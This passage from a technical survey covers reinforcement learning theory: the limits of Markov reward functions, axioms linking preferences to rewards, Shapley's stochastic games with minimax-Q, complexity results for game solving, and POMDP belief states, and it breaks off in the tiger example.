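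Vamplew and colleagues also object to a single scalar reward on safety grounds. Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and ends up quarrying, persuading people to help and founding a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. But a vector of rewards that left out human welfare would be just as dangerous. They argue more convincingly that an agent with separate objectives can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and can report which trade-off it made.

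### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a goal that Markov rewards cannot express, even with only two states and two actions. The goal is to take a different action in each state. For example, a canteen manager might want fish at one meal and meat at the other each day, in either order. The actions are serving fish and serving meat, and the states are "lunch" and "dinner", which alternate whatever the cook serves.

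Write f(a) for the discounted total of all the lunch rewards if the cook always serves a at lunch, and g(b) for the same total at dinner. The dishes don't affect which meal comes next, so the value of a policy is simply f(a) + g(b). The two acceptable policies are worth

f(fish) + g(meat) and f(meat) + g(fish),

and the two unacceptable ones are worth

f(fish) + g(fish) and f(meat) + g(meat).

Under any reward function, the two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones. No reward function can therefore make each acceptable policy worth more than each unacceptable one, because the acceptable pair would then have a larger total.

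Changing the discount factor or letting the actions affect the transitions doesn't help. If a policy is not optimal in every state, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good everywhere. But here, changing an acceptable policy's action in either state makes the policy unacceptable. Both acceptable policies would therefore have to be optimal in every state, so both actions would be optimal in both states and all four policies would tie.

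The canteen manager's goal is a *set of acceptable policies*, one of three kinds of task that Abel and colleagues define. A *policy order* ranks policies and may leave some pairs unranked. A *trajectory order* ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length, so it can express a preference such as reaching a goal safely within 30 steps or, failing that, a nearer goal within 20. A reward function expresses a task if the values it gives policies from the starting state, or the returns it gives trajectories, match the required division or ranking. Each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

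Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. If a robot's state is just its position on a grid, no Markov reward can express the goal of always moving in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets were inexpressible, and the inexpressible share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

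They also proved that, for each kind of task, an algorithm can find a suitable reward function in polynomial time or report that none exists. The algorithm works because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. The value is the sum, over all states and actions, of R(s,a) times the expected discounted number of times the agent takes a in s. For a given policy, the transition probabilities determine those numbers. The requirement that one policy be worth more than another is therefore a linear inequality with the rewards as unknowns, and a linear program can solve a set of these inequalities. When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

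The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description can be enormous, since a full ranking has to list every policy. The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

### The fifth axiom

Bowling and colleagues looked for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward exists. They started from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, without assuming any particular environment. Let t be a single step, meaning an observation and the action that follows it, and let t·h be the history in which t comes first and h follows. Their theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, if and only if some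 utility function represents them and has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h).

The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. This shows when a utility over complete outcomes can be split into step-by-step rewards, a question that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem left open.

According to the fifth axiom, putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1. Lotteries make "strength of preference" precise. Suppose someone prefers a concert to a lecture, and t is an hour's queue. The axiom requires indifference between these two lotteries:

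- a chance of 1/(1+γ) of queueing and then hearing the concert, and otherwise the lecture with no queue;
- a chance of 1/(1+γ) of queueing and then hearing the lecture, and otherwise the concert with no queue.

With γ = 1 the chances are even, and the person must not care which event the queue comes before.

One direction of the proof takes only a few lines. Replace the concert with any history h and the lecture with the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0. Indifference means that the two lotteries have equal expected utility, so

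u(t·h)/(1+γ) = u(t)/(1+γ) + γ·u(h)/(1+γ).

Multiplying by 1+γ gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ·u(h), and u(t) is the reward r(t).

The canteen manager violates the axiom. After a fish lunch, the manager prefers a meat dinner to a fish dinner. Since γ can't be negative, the axiom requires the manager to prefer the meat dinner when comparing the two dinners on their own. But after a meat lunch the manager prefers a fish dinner, which by the same reasoning requires the opposite preference. The axiom excludes every goal in which the past reverses the ranking of possible futures, such as keeping a promise, where the right thing to do now depends on what one said earlier.

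In the theorem, the discount γ(t) may vary from step to step, so preferences that satisfy all five axioms may still not fit an MDP with one constant γ. Bowling and colleagues also assume that a preference between two policies depends only on the histories they produce. This excludes goals about what an agent would do in situations that never arise, although a designer may well care how a machine would behave in an emergency.

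Psychologists have found many violations of the original four axioms in human choices. Bowling and colleagues reply that these violations are facts about behaviour, and that a person can pursue a rational goal badly. That is a fair reply when the choices are mistakes, but it doesn't account for people who stand by Allais's pattern of choices after reflection.

### Goals that break the other axioms

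Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an agent for which one outcome, a critical safety failure, is so bad that no benefit justifies any extra chance of it. This preference violates continuity, and no finite penalty produces it. If the penalty for a failure is a million, an agent that maximises expected reward will accept a one-in-ten-million chance of failure to get a reward of 2 instead of 1, because the risk lowers its expected reward by only about 0.1.

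The mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that preferences without continuity still have a numerical form if they satisfy the other three axioms. Each outcome gets a list of numbers, and we compare lists as a dictionary orders words, with later entries only breaking ties. Shakerinava and colleagues extended this to rewards that arrive over time. With a single unsafe outcome, two entries are enough. The agent first maximises the probability of staying safe, then picks the policy with the highest expected reward among the safest ones. Much of the theory of MDPs still holds. In particular, as long as the agent discounts every entry, some policy that never randomises is best from every state.

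Such an agent would, however, give up any amount of reward for a millionth of a percentage point of safety. If it estimates probabilities from data, exact ties in safety will hardly ever occur, so the second entry will hardly ever matter. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice. For a finite task with a known environment and a fixed number of steps, a scalar reward can also select the same policy. Only finitely many policies never randomise, so those that differ in safety differ by at least some minimum amount, and a large enough penalty makes that amount outweigh everything else.

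In a *constrained MDP*, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Such goals can violate independence as well as continuity. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food within a risk limit. Suppose it gets 10 units of food at a 4% risk in the open, or 6 units at no risk under cover, and its average risk must not exceed 2%. Its best plan is to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, which yields an average of 8 units at a 2% risk. No scalar reward can make this the only optimal plan. The value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the two options, so if the coin toss is optimal, always feeding in the open is optimal too, even though it breaks the limit.

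Independence fails here because the ranking of the two options reverses when each is mixed with cover. Cover alone is better than the open alone, which is over the limit. If each option is replaced with a coin toss between that option and cover, the first is still cover, with 6 units, but the second yields an average of 8 units and is within the limit, so it is now better.

Bowling and colleagues regard this as a fault in the goal, arguing that the best way to continue shouldn't depend on events that could have happened but didn't. Once the coin has sent the animal into the open, the animal faces a 4% risk. The average is 2% only because it includes the outcome that didn't occur. This objection is strong for a single animal making a single choice, but weaker for a company with a thousand taxis and a limit on its overall accident rate, because the cautious taxis that bring down the average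 actually exist.

Aversion to risk can also be hard to express in a reward function. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to take a further 0 or 1. It aims to maximise the average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a score of 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The best policy therefore has to remember the first payment, even though that payment no longer affects what the agent can earn.

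Bowling and colleagues attribute this to the fifth axiom and note that a larger state solves it. They are right about the best policy in this example, but penalising variance also violates independence. The same formula scores a certain 2 above a certain 1, but it scores a 50% chance of 2 (−2) below a 50% chance of 1 (−0.25). An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total is also cautious, but it satisfies all four axioms.

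Critics have also questioned completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among three assumptions that have shaped the field. In response, Hamidi and Deacon argued from evolution that grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and that no common scale ranks one above the other. Their argument concerns a process that produces many species, so it applies less directly to an agent that must choose between two actions. They also say that they are not contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms.

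### Adding memory to the state

The standard reply to cases like the canteen is to enlarge the state. "Dinner" can be split into "dinner after a fish lunch" and "dinner after a meat lunch", with a reward of 1 for serving the dish that wasn't served at lunch. Every optimal policy then serves one of each, and the change adds only one state. For the cautious agent with the square-root goal, it is enough to add its running total to the state.

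In principle this works for any preferences that satisfy the original four axioms, because the instalments that Bowling and colleagues describe become a Markov reward once the state contains the whole history. But if each step can go ten ways, there are 10^20 histories of 20 steps. The agent also never returns to a state, because its history is always growing. Q-learning, which averages over repeated visits to a state, would have nothing to average. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on full histories are a reasonable target for learning. A designer can avoid the problem by recording only the part of the past that matters, but must first work out which part that is.

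The agent also has to see the added memory. If only the manager keeps track of lunch, the cook gets a reward of 1 for a meat dinner one day and 0 the next without being able to see why, and the problem becomes partially observable.

Rewards on full histories also make the hypothesis less informative, because they can make any deterministic behaviour optimal. The designer only has to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the designer had in mind. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can encode any behaviour in a reward chosen to induce it. But to write such a reward, the designer must already know what the agent should do in every situation, which the agent was supposed to work out.

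Memory doesn't fix violations of the other axioms. The animal with a risk budget still needs to randomize its choices however much it remembers, and remembering the past cannot make a finite penalty infinite.

### Rewards as a language for goals

Abel and Ho, who both worked on the 2021 result, proposed a different way to think about the dispute in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (September 2026). They compare a reward function to a sentence. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which policies are better. They take the meaning of a reward function to be the ranking of policies it produces. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, as an active sentence and its passive version can.

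On this view, Markov rewards are one language for stating goals, and the theorems of 2021 and 2022 describe what it can express. Researchers can compare it with other languages. Markov rewards express relatively little, but they suit dynamic programming methods such as value iteration and policy iteration. Constrained and lexicographic goals express more, as does temporal logic, which can state rules about the order of events, such as "wash your hands before you touch the food". *Stock-augmented* methods add the return so far to the state, which lets an agent aim to keep its total return within a chosen range.

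Abel and Ho leave open which axioms should connect rewards and preferences, and which of the two a designer should begin with. Reinforcement learning has nearly always begun with the reward, largely because rewards are easy to compute with. Researchers have hardly studied how long a description preferences would need if designers began with them instead. The canteen manager's preference takes one short sentence in English, but a ranking of all the policies in Howard's Sears model would have 2^50 entries.

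## Several decision makers: Shapley's stochastic games

Every model solved so far has one decision-maker. The customers in the catalogue problem respond to mailings, but the model represents their responses as random events. In a *stochastic game*, also called a *Markov game*, two or more players act in each state, and each has a payoff function. Lloyd Shapley's original model has two players whose payoffs add up to zero.

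### From a maximum to the value of a matrix game

In each round of Shapley's game, both players see the state s and choose actions at the same time, a for the row player and b for the column player. The column player pays the row player R(s,a,b), and the game moves to state s' with probability P(s'|s,a,b). The row player tries to maximize the discounted total of these payments, and the column player tries to minimize it. Instead of using a discount factor, Shapley gave every round some chance of ending the game. The effect is the same, because if the game continues after each round with probability γ, the expected value of a payment due after t rounds is γ^t times its amount. An MDP is the special case in which one player has only one action in every state.

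The Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions. With two players, a maximum over one player's actions is not enough, because the result of each action depends on what the opponent does. Shapley replaced the maximum with the value of a one-shot game. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every finite two-person zero-sum game has a *value*. The row player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least this value on average, and the column player has one that keeps the row player's average from exceeding it. The value of matching pennies, for example, is 0.

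Suppose both players know what each state is worth from tomorrow on. Today's decision is then a one-shot game, whose table contains today's payment plus the discounted worth of tomorrow's state. Shapley's equation is

V(s) = val over a, b of [ R(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a,b) V(s') ],

where "val" stands for the value of that table.

Value iteration still works. The contraction argument for MDPs relied on the fact that a maximum can't change by more than the largest change in the numbers it is taken over, and the value of a table has the same property. If no entry falls by more than D, the row player can keep the old strategy and lose at most D on average, so the value falls by at most D. The same argument for the column player shows that if no entry rises by more than D, the value rises by at most D. So if two guesses at V differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after one round, and repeated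 rounds converge to a single solution V\*.

Each player can secure these values. Suppose the row player always uses the mixed strategy that is optimal for the current state's table. Whatever the column player does, today's payment plus γ·V\*(s') averages at least V\*(s). The same holds on every later day, so the discounted payments from the first n days plus γ^n times the value of the state reached also average at least V\*(s). As n grows, the last term vanishes, so the payments alone average at least V\*(s). The column player can keep the average total at or below V\*(s) by the same method.

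Both policies are *stationary*, meaning they depend only on the current state. The guarantee holds even against an opponent who remembers the whole history and knows the policy in advance. As in an MDP, neither player gains from memory, but here they may need to randomise.

### A game with an irrational value

Take a game with a single state and γ = 1/2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | Pays 2, play continues | Pays 0, play ends |
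| **Bottom** | Pays 0, play ends | Pays 1, play ends |

Let v be the value of the game. The top-left cell is worth 2 + v/2, because it pays 2 and the players then face the same game a round later. The other cells are worth 0, 0 and 1. The row player should choose top with a probability p that gives the same result against left and right, so p(2 + v/2) = 1 − p. This gives p = 1/(3 + v/2). The row player then gets 1 − p on average, so

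v = (2 + v/2)/(3 + v/2).

Multiplying out gives v² + 5v − 4 = 0, whose positive solution is v = (−5 + √41)/2, or about 0.7016. Starting from zero, value iteration produces 0.6667, 0.7000 and 0.7015 in its first three rounds.

The row player chooses top about 29.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% if play always ended after one round. The possibility of another round makes top less common, even though only top can lead to one, because the column player now has more to lose from left. If the row player still chose top 33.3% of the time, the column player would choose right every time and hold the row player to 0.667.

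The game's value is irrational, even though γ and every number in the table are rational. This can't happen in an MDP, because once the best policy is fixed, its values solve linear equations with rational coefficients and so are rational. The optimum of a linear program with rational data is rational for the same reason, so no such program can have this game's value as its optimum, although one program was enough for the toymaker. Linear programming does solve the table in each round of value iteration, because the guess at v is a known number. In the full problem, v is unknown and is multiplied by the unknown probabilities, which makes the equation quadratic. A computer can only approximate the value or describe it as the root of a polynomial.

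### Soccer on a grid

Reinforcement learning adopted Shapley's model in 1994, in Michael Littman's *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, call Markov games a standard framework for learning with several agents. Littman changed Q-learning in two places. The learner keeps an estimate Q(s,a,b) for each combination of its own action and the opponent's, and the update

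Q(s,a,b) ← Q(s,a,b) + α [ r + γ V(s') − Q(s,a,b) ]

uses the value of the table of estimates at s' as V(s'), in place of a maximum. Littman called the method *minimax-Q*. Its main cost is a small linear program at every step.

The test was a simplified game of soccer on a grid of four squares by five. Each of the two players occupies one square and chooses to move north, south, east or west or to stand still. The computer carries out the two moves in random order. A player who tries to enter the other's square stays put and, if carrying the ball, loses it. A player scores a point by taking the ball into the opponent's goal. Both players then return to their starting squares, and one of them, chosen at random, gets the ball. The discount factor was 0.9. A defender who knows which way an attacker will go can block the attacker indefinitely, so a good attacker has to be unpredictable.

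Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which ignored the opponent's actions. In each pair, one policy trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. Each policy then played a random opponent, a hand-written opponent with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a *challenger*, which was a new Q-learner trained for a million steps to beat that policy while it was held fixed. The table shows the percentage of games each policy won.

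| Policy | Against random | Against hand-written | Against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, trained against random | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Q-learning, trained against Q-learning | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0 |

The four policies did about equally well against the random opponent. The last policy did best against the hand-written player but lost every game to its challenger, because it never randomised and the challenger only had to find one way to stop it. A policy can therefore do well against the opponents it was tested against and still be completely exploitable.

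Minimax-Q did better, winning 35.0% and 37.5% of decided games, but the learned policies were not yet optimal. Soccer on this grid is symmetric, so a player following Shapley's optimal policy should win at least half the decided games against any opponent. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that minimax-Q converges to Shapley's values under conditions like those for Q-learning.

### When the payoffs don't cancel

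Shapley's equation relies on each table having a single value. When the payoffs can be anything, a table may have several equilibria that pay differently, and there is no longer one number to put in place of the maximum. Even when the players take turns, so that only one of them has a choice in each state, value iteration can fail. Suppose Ann and Bob play this game with γ = 3/4:

| Whose turn | Action | Ann gets | Bob gets | Next turn |
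|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | Keep | 1 | 0 | Ann's |
| Ann's | Pass | 0 | 3 | Bob's |
| Bob's | Keep | 3 | 1 | Bob's |
| Bob's | Pass | 0 | 0 | Ann's |

If Bob always keeps the turn, Ann should pass it to him, because receiving 3 a round from the next round on is worth 9 to her, while keeping the turn forever is worth 4. But if Ann always passes, Bob should pass too, to collect 3 from her repeatedly. If Bob always passes, Ann should keep, and if Ann always keeps, Bob should keep. So no pair of deterministic stationary policies is an equilibrium.

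Value iteration goes through the same cycle, and its values never converge. With one round left, both players keep. With two left, Ann passes and Bob keeps. With three, both pass. With four, Ann keeps and Bob passes. With five, both keep again.

The game does have a stationary equilibrium, in which Ann passes with probability 2/3 and Bob with probability 5/12. At these probabilities, each is indifferent between keeping and passing. Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has at least one stationary equilibrium. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (Hansen and Nie, 2025) describes the idea behind such results. Each update takes a guess at everyone's values and policies, updates the values, and lets each player switch to the actions that look best one step ahead. The equilibria are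 exactly the guesses that this update can leave unchanged. As in Nash's proof, a fixed-point theorem shows that at least one such guess exists. However, repeating the update doesn't always lead to an equilibrium, and it doesn't in Ann and Bob's game.

Other games have too many equilibria. Suppose two offices choose each day between an old software system and a new one. An office that uses the old system gets a payoff of 3 whatever the other does. An office that uses the new one gets 4 if the other also uses it and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, always using the new system is an equilibrium worth 40 to each office, and always using the old one is an equilibrium worth 30. Neither office can escape the worse equilibrium profitably by switching alone.

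Learning can favour the worse equilibrium. If both offices begin by experimenting at random, each finds that the new system averages 2 a day and the old one 3, so both drift towards the old system. Game theorists call the old system *risk-dominant* because it is the better choice for an office that has no idea what the other will do. Garrido-Merchán counts this among the failures of independent learning, since noisy learners can end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium even though another gives everyone a higher payoff.

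With several players, memory also matters. Suppose the two shops from the prisoner's dilemma set their prices every day. The only stationary equilibrium is to undercut every day, which at γ = 0.9 is worth 10 to each shop. Now suppose each shop keeps its price high until either one undercuts, and then undercuts forever. Keeping the price high is worth 3/(1−γ) = 30, while cheating is worth 5 today and 1 a day afterwards, a discounted total of 14. High prices are therefore also an equilibrium, and remain one for any γ of at least 1/2. The shops only need to remember whether anyone has ever undercut, and if the modeller adds that record to the state, their strategies become stationary. The record matters only because the other shop acts on it. In an MDP it would be useless, because it wouldn't affect future rewards or transitions.

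### Learning at the same time

Ann could run Q-learning and treat Bob as part of her environment. This is valid if Bob's policy is fixed, because averaging over his choices gives her the ordinary rewards and transition probabilities of an MDP. But Bob is learning too. Passing is worth 9 to her while he keeps the turn, but 2.25 once he starts passing it straight back and she has to go back to keeping. Her estimate, built up over many rounds, is then based on a policy he no longer follows. When she adapts, his estimates go out of date too. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*, and the convergence theorem for Q-learning doesn't apply to it.

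In Littman's experiment, each challenger faced an opponent with a fixed policy, and therefore an MDP, so ordinary Q-learning was appropriate. The two Q-learners that trained against each other used the same algorithm but did not face an MDP.

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three senses in which a game can be an MDP or a related model. Some pairs of models are the same *by definition*, so their equivalence needs no proof. For example, a stochastic game with a common payoff and private signals is a Dec-POMDP, and the two names come from different fields.

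In other cases a theorem provides an *exact reduction*, which turns one model into another while preserving the values and the solutions. For example, a planner can solve a Dec-POMDP as an MDP whose state is the joint probability distribution of the hidden state and the players' private histories. This MDP is deterministic but has infinitely many states. The planner needs the transition and signal probabilities to compute each new state, so a team that has to learn those probabilities by acting can't use the reduction directly.

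The remaining games only look like MDPs. Garrido-Merchán's example is the independent learner, which faces an MDP while the other agents keep their policies fixed, but not while they learn. He complains that researchers often state this kind of correspondence as though it were a definition. The distinction matters in practice because a designer who trains two agents with single-agent software gets none of the guarantees that came with it.

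### How hard turn-based games are

In a *turn-based* game, or game with perfect information, only one player has a choice in each state. If the game is also zero-sum and discounted, Shapley noted, neither player needs to randomise, because each table has a single row or column and its value is its largest or smallest entry. The irrational values no longer arise either.

Anne Condon studied a version of Shapley's games in 1992 in which one player tries to reach a target, the other tries to prevent it, and chance makes some of the moves. She showed that deciding whether the first player can succeed with at least a given probability is in both NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Here the proof of a "yes" is the first player's best policy, and the proof of a "no" is the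 opponent's. Once either policy is fixed, the other player faces an MDP, which the checker can solve. Problems with short proofs of both answers often turn out to have fast algorithms, as linear programming did, but for more than thirty years nobody found one for Condon's games.

Games with a fixed discount factor are easier to solve. In *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010) extended Ye's result for MDPs to two players. As with one player, the bound was useless when γ could be extremely close to 1. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) still listed that case as open in October 2026.

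The answer came in two stages that autumn. In October, Soleymani and Farina published a *quasipolynomial* algorithm, whose running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. Value iteration needs a number of rounds proportional to 1/(1−γ), whereas their bound depends on the logarithm of that number. For d states and an accuracy of ε, the algorithm takes at most

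(log 1/((1−γ)ε))^(C log² d)

steps, where C is a constant.

The algorithm starts with a d-dimensional cube that must contain the true values, with one dimension per state. In each round it shortens every side by an eighth by moving one of the two opposite faces inward. If the true value of a state lies close to one face, the algorithm must move the other. Nearly all the computation goes into deciding which face to move. A crude test, which involves solving problems with half as many states, can recognise a face that is extremely close to the solution. The algorithm runs this test many times and takes a majority vote, a machine-learning technique called *boosting*.

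This procedure works for any contraction of the right kind, whether or not it comes from a game. At about the same time, OpenAI released its own quasipolynomial algorithms, which the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists under mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, those algorithms use a special property of games: raising the estimates of future values never lowers the resulting estimates of current values.

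The second stage followed in November. Kalai reports a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information. This settles the question that Condon's result raised. It also applies well beyond Condon's games, because Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen had shown that a polynomial-time algorithm for those games would yield one for turn-based games with discounted or long-run average payoffs. Many pages still describe the problem as open. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), which appeared in the same month, also does so.

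Dorfman and Zwick's own theorem concerns turn-based games without chance in which only the long-run average counts. They proved that knowing the value of every state doesn't make it substantially easier to find optimal strategies. With discounting, each player can use the values to find an optimal strategy by looking just one step ahead. With averages, the values may not be enough. The toymaker's gain was the same in both states, so he also needed the relative values to decide whether to advertise. Given the November algorithm, both tasks take polynomial time.

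### Simultaneous moves

The November result doesn't cover games like soccer, where the players move at the same time. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm can approximate the values of such games in quasipolynomial time if the payoffs are discounted. Games with long-run average payoffs are harder, because playing well may require either unlimited memory or very small probabilities.

A game called the Big Match shows the need for memory. Each day the column player secretly picks 0 or 1, and the row player guesses the number, receiving a payoff of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. After a guess of 0, the game goes on as before. The first time the row player guesses 1, that day's payoff repeats forever.

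The column player can hold the average to 1/2 by tossing a coin. No stationary policy guarantees the row player an average above 0. If the row player never guesses 1, the column player always picks 1. If the row player guesses 1 with some fixed probability, the column player always picks 0, and the row player eventually guesses 1 and gets 0 forever. But David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson proved in 1968 that the row player can get as close to 1/2 as desired by adjusting the probability of guessing 1 based on the column player's past picks.

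Discounting removes the difficulty, as Shapley's theorem implies. The row player should guess 1 with probability 1/11 at γ = 0.9 and 1/101 at γ = 0.99, and the discounted average is 1/2 in both cases. As γ approaches 1, this probability goes to zero, and the limiting policy, which never guesses 1, guarantees the row player nothing.

In games where the aim is to reach a target, near-optimal stationary policies exist, but they may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponentially many digits. Condon's argument then fails, because the best policy is no longer a short proof. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless proved that deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in NP and coNP, both for reaching a target and for long-run averages. It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

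Comparing the value with a threshold exactly is harder still, because the value may be irrational. Asadi and Chatterjee proved that this is at least as hard as PosSLP. The input to PosSLP is a short list of additions, subtractions and multiplications that produces a whole number, and the task is to decide whether that number is positive. Repeated squaring can give the number exponentially many digits, so computing it directly may take far too long.

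### Finding an equilibrium with general payoffs

With general payoffs, the usual measure of difficulty is the class PPAD, which contains search problems whose solutions must exist for the same reason that a path with one end must have another. The path may run through exponentially many points, and there is no known way to find the other end in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is *PPAD-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. A one-shot game can be treated as a stochastic game with a single state, so finding an equilibrium of a stochastic game is at least as hard.

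This argument doesn't apply to turn-based games, because a one-shot game in which only one player has a choice is trivial. But in 2023 Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two players who take turns and γ = 1/2. Finding an approximate equilibrium, from which nobody can gain more than some small constant by deviating, is also PPAD-hard. Hansen and Nie proved that the two-player problem is in PPAD, which makes it PPAD-complete. They put the constant at just under 0.0006 when payoffs are per-round averages between 0 and 1. They also showed that two-player turn-based games with rational data always have a rational stationary equilibrium, while some three-player games have only an irrational one.

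Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's theorem applies to policies that must be close to an equilibrium from every starting state. They relied on an unproved conjecture, called *PCP for PPAD*, for the weaker requirement that the policies do well on average over starting states. One can write any PPAD problem as a circuit with loops, where the task is to find values for the wires that make every gate approximately correct. The conjecture is that the task stays just as hard if a small fixed fraction of the gates may be wrong.

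In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of a PCP theorem for PPAD, which is listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection*. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem for one of its results, but still states that result conditionally until human experts have verified the proof. If the proof holds, it should also remove the condition from the 2023 result, which relies on the same conjecture.

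The hardness comes from requiring stationary policies. If γ = 1/2 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, everything after the twentieth round contributes less than a millionth to the per-round average. In a turn-based game, a computer can start at round 20 and work backwards, choosing the better action for whoever has the turn. This quickly produces policies that are very nearly an equilibrium, but they depend on the number of rounds left, as Ann's and Bob's did.

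With simultaneous moves, each step of this backward calculation is itself a one-shot game, whose Nash equilibria are hard to find. A *correlated equilibrium* is easier to find. In it, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player which action to take, and no player gains by disobeying. Linear programming can find one for any one-shot game given as a table. Anagnostides and colleagues report that correlated equilibria can also be computed efficiently in stochastic games with a fixed number of rounds and a fixed number of players.

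## Acting on hidden information: the tiger problem

In the stochastic games of the previous section, every player could see the current state, but many decision-makers can't. A doctor, for example, sees a patient's symptoms but not the disease itself. Howard pictured an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adds fog to the pond, so the frog is unsure which pad it is on but can gather information before it jumps.

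A partially observable MDP (POMDP) has everything an MDP has, plus a set of signals and the probability O(o|s',a) of receiving signal o when action a has led to state s'. The agent knows all of this but not the current state, so it has to choose its actions based on its past actions and signals.

According to Monahan, Alvin Drake developed the first explicit model of this kind, in the early 1960s. Karl Johan Åström worked out much of the theory in 1965, and Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 how to compute exact solutions over a finite horizon. Early applications included machine maintenance, quality control and internal auditing. AI researchers took up the model in the 1990s. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman presented the model as a formal basis for planning and found the existing algorithms very inefficient.

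### Beliefs as states

A history gets longer with every step, so it is awkward to base a policy on. The agent can replace it with a *belief state* b, which gives the probability b(s) of each state s given the history. This loses nothing relevant, because the belief contains all that the history reveals about the current state, and by the Markov property the rest of the history has no effect on the future.

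After action a and signal o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b'(s') = O(o|s',a) Σ P(s'|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a).

The sum over all states s gives the probability that the action has led to s', before the signal is considered. Multiplying by O(o|s',a) gives more weight to states that make the signal likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates the update with a robot in a row of four cells. The robot recognises the third cell, its goal, but the other three look the same. Each move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way otherwise, and walls at the ends keep the robot in the row. It starts in one of the three plain cells with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal. Before this observation is taken into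 account, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The observation rules out the third cell, and dividing the rest by their total gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east with the same result, the probability of the fourth cell is 0.74, even though the robot has seen only cells that look the same.

The old belief, the action and the signal determine the new belief, so beliefs are themselves the states of an ordinary MDP. The reward for an action is its average reward over the states, weighted by the belief. This may look like a reward for wishful thinking, but the agent can't choose its belief. If the model is correct, the weighted average is what the agent will actually receive on average. The Bellman equation becomes

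V(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) R(s,a) + γ Σ P(o|b,a) V(b') ],

where the second sum runs over signals and b' is the belief that follows each one. The drawback is that even two hidden states produce infinitely many beliefs.

### The tiger

In the best-known example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one, chosen at random with equal probability, and a prize is behind the other. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can instead listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, a new round begins with the tiger again placed at random.

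Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b), or 110b − 100. A left signal and a right signal cancel out, so only the difference between the number of left and right signals matters.

| Lead | Belief in the favoured side | Value of opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
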